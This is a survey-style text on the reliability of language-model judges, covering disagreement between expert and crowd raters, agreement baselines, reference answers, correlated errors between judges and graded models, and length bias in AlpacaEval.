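Researchers can test whether the choice of raters matters with SummEval, the collection of news summaries used in several studies of judges. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, following the same instructions. Narayanan compared the scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with each panel's average ratings. The table gives the correlations.

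| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge would look fairly good to a researcher who had only the expert ratings and useless to one who had only the crowd ratings.

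Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts' ratings from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. A weak judge doesn't explain this gap, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Random clicking doesn't explain it either, because the crowdworkers' ratings predicted each other.

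Narayanan also checked whether the crowdworkers had formed one overall impression of each summary and repeated it for all four qualities. To some extent they had, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts'. The crowdworkers' ratings hardly depended on length. The pattern was the same when Narayanan used the judge's most probable score instead of the expected value.

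The two panels seem to have rated different things. The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the crowd's variance. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. If, for example, the crowdworkers gave higher marks when the news story was interesting, they would agree with each other quite well, but their ratings wouldn't help anyone choose a summarisation system.

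Correcting for noise in the ratings, as Contreras did for the personality traits, doesn't reveal this problem. For coherence, the average ratings have a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. The correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03. It only removes the effect of random disagreement among raters, and averaging five crowdworkers had already removed most of that. A researcher with only the crowd panel would see reliable ratings and a correlation near zero, and would probably blame the judge.

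None of this proves that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, which raised their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.41 to 0.71. In the first round they had agreed less than the crowdworkers, who rated once, anonymously, and reached 0.49. The expert ratings are still clearly more useful for comparing systems, since it is hard to believe that all 16 were equally good.

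This evidence comes from one dataset, but Narayanan points to a precedent in machine translation. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate translations that crowdworkers had already scored, and the two groups' ratings produced quite different rankings of the translation systems. Some automatic metrics also agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowdworkers did. Researchers can rarely run this check because few datasets include ratings of the same items by two separate panels.

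### Why a judge can seem better than a person

Even with suitable raters, a comparison can favour the judge when researchers compare the judge with a *pooled label*, such as the average or median of several people's ratings, but compare people only with each other. This happened with GPT-5's scores for creative work.

Suppose four people mark each answer as pass or fail. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge is also right 80% of the time. The table shows the expected agreement on all answers, on the 41% where the four people are unanimous, and on the 59% where they are not.

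| | All answers | Unanimous | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 100% | 46% |
| One person and the majority of the other three | 74% | 100% | 55% |
| Judge and the majority of three people | 74% | 80% | 70% |

Suppose a judge and four people each choose correctly between two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree 68% of the time. The majority of three people is right about 90% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake. The judge therefore agrees with the majority 74% of the time, which makes it seem better than a person even though it is equally accurate. The *held-out-human baseline* corrects this by comparing one of the four people with the majority of the other three, which also gives 74% agreement.

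The judge scores higher than the held-out person on the disputed answers, 70% to 55%, because of how those answers are selected. An answer counts as disputed if at least one of the four people dissented, and the held-out person was often a dissenter. The judge's verdict doesn't affect the selection, and a fifth person whose verdict didn't affect it either would also score 70%. The same selection makes the judge look worse on the unanimous answers, where the held-out person agrees with the others by definition.

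*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in published studies of judges for software engineering. In one study, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. The paper looked at how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where the human ratings differed by at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63 (alpha), while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. The held-out-human baseline was 0.57, so GPT-4 led by 0.06, which could be chance. The lead shrank to 0.03 when one group of three raters selected the disputed messages and a different group supplied the ratings.

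The human baseline wasn't enough for code summaries, where each item had only three raters. When all three gave different scores for how adequately a summary described the code, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out human by 0.43 for both Java and Python. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were disputed. The person appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same terms.

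Comparisons over all items avoid the selection problem. In all nine, the best judge from the original study scored below the held-out-human baseline, by 0.03 to 0.30. Newer models made little difference. On the adequacy of Java summaries, agreement with the median was 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.58 for GPT-4-turbo, compared with a human baseline of 0.84.

Some of this shortfall may come from how the judges use the scale, because alpha counts it as disagreement when a judge is always a point too strict. He and colleagues also propose a measure based on the distance between the judge's score and each person's score, with more weight on items where people agree. On the conciseness of Java summaries, all three frontier models they tested did worse on this measure than scores drawn at random from the overall distribution of human ratings. It seems unlikely that these models are worse than chance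 at recognizing conciseness, so they were probably applying a different standard from the human raters.

### Judges that agree with each other

An evaluator without human ratings might run several model judges and trust the verdicts they share. This measures the judges' reliability, but it can't replace a test of validity, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In that study, GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how fully the analyses carried out each of the four steps in the Court's reasoning. The human ratings covered 22 cases.

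The judges agreed with each other much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But the judges' rank correlation with the students' average scores was only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges followed a pattern that models share but that differs from human judgment.

Models that learned from similar text can share mistakes, and so agree with each other when they are wrong. In this study, the students found the analyses weakest on the fourth step, whether restricting free expression was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three prompts used to produce the analyses, the judges gave their lowest marks to the third step, whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. The fourth step often depends on practical matters. In one case, the Court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large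 numbers of printouts sent to prisoners, a point GPT-5.4's analysis missed.

The judges' weak correlations with the students are only limited evidence against the judges. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were near the top of the scale. This narrow range lowers alpha even when raters agree, and it limits how well anyone could correlate with the students' average. If the correlation between two students was as low as their alpha of 0.09, a fourth student's scores would correlate with the average of the three at only about 0.14. All three judges did at least that well. The true correlation between students may be higher than 0.09, because alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

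We therefore can't tell from the study whether these judges are worse than another law student would be. It does show that the judges' agreement with each other is a poor guide to their agreement with people. On the broader question of which prompt produced the best analyses, the students and all three judges gave the same ranking.

### Questions with several defensible answers

Raters may also disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer. Whether a joke is toxic can depend on who tells it and to whom, which a grading prompt may not specify. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. They argue that the usual way of collecting ratings hides it, because raters have to choose one option even if they find several acceptable. Raters can instead mark every option they consider reasonable,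 which gives a *response set*.

Suppose 100 people have to say whether a reply is toxic, and 30 say yes and 70 say no. If all 70 think "no" is the only reasonable answer, 30 people would accept the label "toxic". If half of the 70 lean towards "no" but also find "yes" reasonable, 65 people would accept it. A developer who blocks replies when at least half of people would accept the label should keep the reply in the first case and block it in the second. More yes-or-no ratings wouldn't help to distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same 30 to 70 split.

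Agreement with a person can mislead an evaluator choosing a judge when both must pick a single option. The judge and the person may consider the same options reasonable but pick different ones, and so seem to disagree. Another judge may view the options differently from the person but pick the same one by luck.

Judges differ a lot in how often they would accept more than one answer. When they had to say whether a summary was fluent and answered no, the estimated chance that they would also accept yes ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ratings best by one common measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a more accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Picking GPT-3.5 Turbo for its agreement would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

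Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by the usual agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, which record every option a rater finds acceptable. The judges were tested on deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many had a certain property. In the existing datasets, people had to pick a single option, so the researchers had to assume how often they would have accepted another, based on the range measured in judges. The researchers could not check this assumption, and the size of the loss depends on it.

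The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend response sets where that isn't possible. For a dataset that already has forced choices, they found that collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Response sets may cost more to collect because they can take raters more effort.

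### When may a judge replace a rater?

A correlation of 0.5 or an accuracy of 70% doesn't tell an evaluator whether to use the judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person and check, for each item, whether the judge's label or that person's label is closer to the labels of the others.
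2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The judge beats this person if its own share is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

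Suppose the judge is closer to the other annotators on 10 of 100 items, the held-out person is closer on 18, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 82% and the person's is 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to be significantly above 70%, and it passes easily. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to be significantly above 80%, and it fails. A judge can therefore pass even though the person was closer nearly twice as often. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. This may make sense given the cost of annotators, but it makes the test most lenient for the tasks that need the most expertise.

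Even so, none of their six models passed on MT-Bench or SummEval with a plain prompt. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts on 68% of the comparisons and didn't beat any of them. This is in tension with the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. But on nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped two models pass on SummEval, but the labels came from people.

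Results also varied within a dataset. When judges rated pictures of skin lesions, they all passed the questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the border was irregular. A pass therefore applies only to the question and the kind of material tested.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly draws a small panel of ratings for each item, replaces one human rating with the judge's, and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if the human panel has an alpha of 0.50, the mixed panel's alpha must stay significantly above 0.45. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) passed. With the best of five prompting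 methods for each combination, 47% passed.

Both tests measure how close a judge is to the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that the judge with a perfect score is the one that always gives the majority label, or the average rating if the labels are numbers. On SummEval, a judge that returned the crowdworkers' average rating would score perfectly against the crowd panel but would still not identify which of the 16 systems wrote better summaries. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when the human raters have an alpha of at least 0.2, but the crowdworkers easily meet that condition with an alpha of about 0.5.

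### Are human ratings good enough to be the standard?

A defender of prompted judges can reply that human judgment is a poor standard for all these tests. People get tired, misread instructions and have biases of their own, so a judge that disagrees with them may be right.

Random errors in human ratings, such as those from carelessness, lower a judge's measured agreement even if the judge is perfect. A judge can also be closer to the raters' shared view than a typical rater is. Omar and colleagues found that in many of the combinations that passed, replacing a human rating with the judge's raised agreement within the panel. Collecting more ratings per item and using a held-out human rater as a baseline solve most of this problem.

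Shared biases are harder to deal with. If human ratings are a biased measure of quality, a judge's low agreement with them doesn't show that the judge is bad. But the bias in the ratings doesn't show that the judge is good either, and nor would high agreement, because the judge may have learned the same biases from human preferences during post-training.

Sometimes an evaluator wants to measure human opinion itself, for example when a company wants to know which answers its customers prefer. Ratings then measure the target directly, and the main question is whether the raters resemble the customers. Omar and colleagues note that a judge can pass their test on a mixed panel while disagreeing with a smaller group within it. They suggest running the test separately for each group if the evaluator wants the judge to represent all of them.

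Evidence from outside the ratings can help when there is a fact to check, provided that it measures the same thing as the ratings. Raina and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the students' scores for GPT-5.4's legal analyses and whether the model had correctly predicted the Court's decision. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a model could predict most decisions correctly by always answering "violation", however poor its reasoning. An evaluator who used the Court's decisions as gold labels would have avoided the noise in the students' ratings but learned almost nothing about the quality of the legal analysis.

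## Can a judge grade answers it could not produce itself?

Evaluators often use a judge that is no more capable than the model it grades. This can work if checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding two factors of 2,491 takes a search, but confirming that 47 × 53 = 2,491 takes one multiplication. Written criteria can also supply expertise that the judge lacks. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, adding detailed rubrics raised the judge's correlation with expert graders from 0.20 to 0.62, although the judge still gave higher scores than the experts did.

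The argument against this is that many answers contain nothing to check except a claim, so the judge has to rely on what it already knows. If it has learned something false, it will reward the same falsehood in an answer and penalise the truth. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example. One question asks what mass of water a man evaporates if he eats 3,000 kcal of food and loses half of that energy through evaporation. The textbook's answer is 2.59 kg. GPT-3.5 calculated 2.76 kg, and all five judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave it full marks. The textbook's figure fits evaporation at body temperature, while GPT-3.5's fits water at its boiling point. The judges probably accepted the boiling-point value because it is more familiar.

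### Judging with and without the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on knowing the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and spent about an hour on each question and its full reference answer. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

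Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself. The judges were given no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or one written by a person. The table shows three of the judges' agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, when they picked the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | Had answered the question correctly | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
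|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. It could sometimes recognise a correct answer that it had failed to produce, but not reliably. Most of the drop can't be due to the questions it failed being harder to grade for other reasons, because a human reference raised kappa to 0.83 on the same questions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gap. Judges preferred an answer written with the help of user feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where they could improve their own answers unaided, and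 72.2% of the time on questions where they couldn't.

Using their own answers as references helped all five judges, but only on questions they could answer. This may explain why results conflict on whether reasoning before a verdict helps. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes grading maths when it solved the problem first, but a judge that gets the solution wrong compares every answer with its own mistake.

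A model can write the reference instead of a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave its answers to all five judges as references. Average kappa for grading single answers was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human ones and 0.46 with none. But somebody has to check a model's answer before using it as a reference. Of the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

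These judges date from 2024, and current models could answer many more of the questions. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) found in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* that even a far stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5, can lack the answer. It graded 4,530 answers about solar cells, which a small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote using six different ways of looking up information. Some questions required one figure from one paper, and others required a median or a trend across many papers. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices.

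| What Claude Opus 5.5 received | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and permitted error | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved passages and database queries | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

Checking an answer here is no easier than producing one, because the judge would have to repeat the calculation. No judge can work out the median of hundreds of measurements from eight passages. Even when the answer was a single figure, Claude accepted 35% of wrong answers if it wasn't given the correct one, because a paper may report several cells and the answer may quote the figure for the wrong one. Claude was nearly perfect when given the correct answer, which shows only that it can compare two figures, but the evaluator needs nothing more from it.

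### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on a reference solution will also follow it when it is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. Without a solution, the average of the five marks was off by 12.7% of the available marks. With the official solution the error fell to 8.3%, and with a deliberately corrupted one it rose to 31.6%. On five questions worth several marks, all the judges gave zero to an answer that people had marked as fully correct.

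Giving the judges correct solutions reduced the cases in which all five gave full marks to a wrong answer from 13 to 2, but the cases in which all five gave zero to a correct answer rose from 9 to 12. The researchers suggest that the judges used the solution as a template and rejected valid answers that looked different.

### Tasks without a single right answer

This is a more serious problem for open-ended tasks, where good answers can differ completely, but references can still help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 judges pairs of answers from five datasets with human preferences, along with a reference written by GPT-4o. They instructed the judges to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that went beyond it. Average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt with no reference.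 An older prompt that included the same reference but little guidance reached only 74.0%, so the instructions mattered as well as the reference.

Weak judges gained most from references. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%. To test whether better references would help strong judges, one of the researchers corrected 23 of GPT-4o's references on a set of 319 difficult pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five pairs. The researchers had chosen those 23 because GPT-4o had misjudged the pairs, so its score on them could hardly fall. But three other judges improved by similar amounts.

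A judge following this prompt could mark down a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference, such as a holiday blog post about travel when the reference is about roasting a turkey. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the researchers excluded brainstorming and open questions from one dataset and kept only the pairs with unanimous human preferences in another.

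Marked examples carry a different risk, which is that judges learn the usual range of marks without learning which answers are better. Yeadon and colleagues found this with physics essays. Five people had marked each of 55 scripts out of 100. Without guidance, the average of the five judges' marks was 13.4 marks away from the human average. After the judges saw marked essays from five other scripts, the gap fell to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks between two typical human markers. But the rank correlation with the human average was only 0.03. Judging by the spread of the human marks, giving every script a 66 would have given an average error of about 2.4.

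The correlation between two human markers was only 0.054, so another person's marks would have correlated with the average of the five at about 0.11. Without guidance, the judges' correlation was 0.09, which is close to that and doesn't show that they were worse than people. Nobody can tell from these marks whether a judge can grade the essays, because the human markers didn't agree on which were good.

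Grading is easier when quality has visible signs. People and judges rated scientific plots on a general quality scale, but they could look for labelled axes and sensible units. The judges' ratings had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with people's ratings.

### Frontier judges on professional work

Tests on professional work show a similar range. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked whether an AI agent had completed tasks and followed written procedures. It agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions (kappa about 0.90), and disagreed with them about as often as two of its own runs disagreed with each other. In *LexRubric* (2026), a much smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, marked legal answers against a rubric and agreed with three legal experts on 79% of items (kappa 0.59).

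The results were much worse when judges had to weigh overall quality for themselves. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems on five qualities, such as accuracy and usefulness. Three frontier models judged the same pairs of answers. Four systems form six pairs, so each model had to order 30 pairs of systems across the five qualities. The published correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered 22 of them as the physicians did, Claude Opus 4.8 ordered 19 and GPT-5.5 ordered 12. Combining the three models gave 14, and guessing would give 15.

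The researchers report that the judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system, a specialised clinical tool called OpenEvidence. But neither GPT-5.5 nor the combined judges can have ranked it first on all five qualities, because doing so would have put at least 15 pairs in the right order. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, which explains part of its poor result. The counts are also imprecise, since physicians rated two of the systems almost equally for accuracy.

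Skill at a task doesn't reliably predict skill at grading it when the standard is a matter of judgment. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that neither a model's own safety nor its general ability consistently predicted how well it judged the safety of other models' answers. On one dataset, gpt-oss-20b gave safe answers but judged safety poorly. On another, a 70B Llama model was a good judge although its own answers were less safe.

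### When judge and model share a mistake

A judge's mistakes distort an evaluation more when the evaluated model makes the same ones. Suppose a judge marks 100 multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are correct. Model A's errors are unrelated to the judge's, model B's are similar to the judge's, and model C is more accurate than the judge and both other models.

| Model | Correct where the judge is right (of 80) | Correct where the judge is wrong (of 20) | Errors shared with the judge | True score | Judged score |
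|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 | 2 | 75 | 62 |
| B | 66 | 4 | 12 | 70 | 78 |
| C | 78 | 12 | 6 | 90 | 84 |

The judge passes an answer if both are right or if both make the same error. The distortion is therefore

judged score − true score = shared errors − correct answers where the judge is wrong

For B this is 12 − 4 = 8, and for A it is 2 − 15 = −13. B scores higher than A, although A is the better model.

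*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two strong models that agree on a "wrong" answer are sometimes right. Models used as judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones.

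A real judge can also change its verdict after reading an answer's reasoning. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity still matters in that case. They measured similarity with a variant of kappa that uses the probability that two models choose the same option, corrected for the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. If both models are right on 80% of four-option questions, they would by chance both be right on 64% and share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42.

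Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Across all the models, similarity to the judge correlated with the judge's scores at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65. However, they measured accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so part of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in the written answers.

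Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with ability among 130 models, even between developers, so using a judge from another company offers less protection as models improve. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem when they tried to combine judges. They compared three language models with cheap classifiers that give a probability for each verdict but write no text. When one classifier, Jev, was wrong but most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors too. Errors here are disagreements with the human label, so the judges may sometimes have shared a different rating standard rather than a mistake.

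Despite this problem, *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal writing, treats the close agreement of four frontier models acting as judges as validation. In a more informative check, GPT-5.2 wrote answers with access to the official rubrics, and the judges gave these 9.96 on average, compared with 6.97 for the best model tested. The judges can evidently recognise an answer that fits the rubric, but this doesn't show that they rank ordinary answers correctly.

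### Ranking the strongest models

The newest models are the hardest to rank because no stronger judge exists. A model outperforms its judge by correctly answering questions the judge gets wrong, but a judge without a reference answer marks many of these correct answers as errors. In the example above, C's true lead over B is 20 points, but its judged lead is 6. A rival whose mistakes are more like the judge's could overtake C in the judged ranking.

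A judge without reference answers can usually still rank systems correctly when their accuracy differs widely. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly ordered 13 of the 15 pairs of solar-cell systems, whose true accuracy ranged from 4.2% to 52.6%. Weaker judges failed even with differences this large. Qwen3-14B gave the top rank to the system that looked nothing up, although it was the least accurate, and accepted 68% of its wrong answers. Qwen3-14B had written those answers itself, but Qwen3-8B, which had not, accepted 91% of them.

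For questions with checkable answers, a verified reference removes most of the problem. It also takes less expert time than labelling every answer, because an hour spent on one question produces a reference that can be used to grade any number of models. This works only if experts can find or verify the answer. For matters of judgment, evaluators still need experts to write criteria or compare answers. Evaluators can use human labels to correct a judge's scores, but if the judge is no better than the model it grades, using it only modestly reduces the number of labels they need.

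Evaluators can also ask for work that is easier to check. One of the solar-cell systems answered by querying a database, and Claude accepted 46.6% of the system's wrong answers when shown only the answers. When Han and colleagues also showed Claude the queries and their results, it caught errors such as a mean calculated in place of a median, but still accepted 26% of the wrong answers.

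## Do judges reward length, layout and order?

An answer's length, its layout and whether it comes first or second can all affect a judge's verdict, whether or not the judge can check its claims. Length is the hardest to correct for, because longer answers are often better. For example, an answer about headaches needs extra words to list the warning signs. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* therefore splits a model's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length.

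A judge's preference for longer answers is a bias only when it exceeds the quality that the extra length adds. Removing the whole preference can make the judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this on SummEval, where people tended to score longer summaries higher. Removing the part of the judge's preferences that correlated with length reduced the share of the best summaries it identified from 52% to 43%.

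### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known attempt to correct for length dates from 2024. AlpacaEval's developers didn't control for length at first because human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. The public leaderboard then showed how easily models could exploit this preference. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%.

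Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(model's answer wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ)

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions, where γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline and ψ is how much this matters for the model under test. The tanh function flattens out, so its value is 0.76 when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and only 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer.

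Dubois and colleagues fit these numbers to the judge's existing verdicts, so the correction needs no human labels. They estimate γₓ from all models on the leaderboard together and the other numbers separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old results. Then they set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

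Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and answers three instructions:

| Length compared with the baseline's answer | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | With the length term at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation longer | 0.76 | 0.3 | 66% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations longer | 0.96 | 0 | 64% | 40% |
| Half a standard deviation shorter | −0.46 | −0.3 | 24% | 33% |
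| Average | | | 51% | 40% |

The judge slightly preferred this model to the baseline, but the regression attributes the lead to length.

On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed the range of the baseline's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Models with short answers rose. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that the voters may reward surface features too.

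The regression can also attribute the effect of quality to length. If a model's longer answers tend to have better content, φ picks up some of the benefit of that content. Dubois and colleagues showed how to exploit this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the bad results to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

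Length instructions still affect the corrected score in ordinary use. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length its developers asked for. Some of those answers may really have been better, so the range doesn't show how much bias remains.

### Why recent measurements disagree

Studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether judges still favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length has become much less of a practical concern, at least with the one grading prompt they used.

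But this correlation measures whether longer answers win without accounting for whether they are better. If people prefer the longer answer in 40 of 100 pairs and a judge prefers it in 50, the judge's verdicts are unrelated to length, even though the judge favours longer answers more than people do. If the judge and people both choose the longer answer in the same 70 pairs, the correlation is positive even though the judge is not biased. The differences between the 21 judges are also too small to interpret, because a correlation from 2,391 pairs has a standard error of about 0.02.

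Comparing a judge's choices with human labels helps detect length bias, but a judge can also pick the longer answer through errors unrelated to length. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction better. In one group of pairs, the worse answer is superficially attractive, and the better answer is longer only 13% of the time. GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer in 40% of these pairs and the better answer in only 58%. A judge that made that many errors without regard to length would have picked the longer answer 44% of the time, so the 40% isn't evidence of length bias, although the researchers treat it as such.

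To isolate the effect of length, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired a base answer with an expanded version for each of 50 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both. The expansion was meant to add elaboration but no new facts, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The length bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The table also gives the equivalent score for layout, which compares formatted text with plain prose.

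| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

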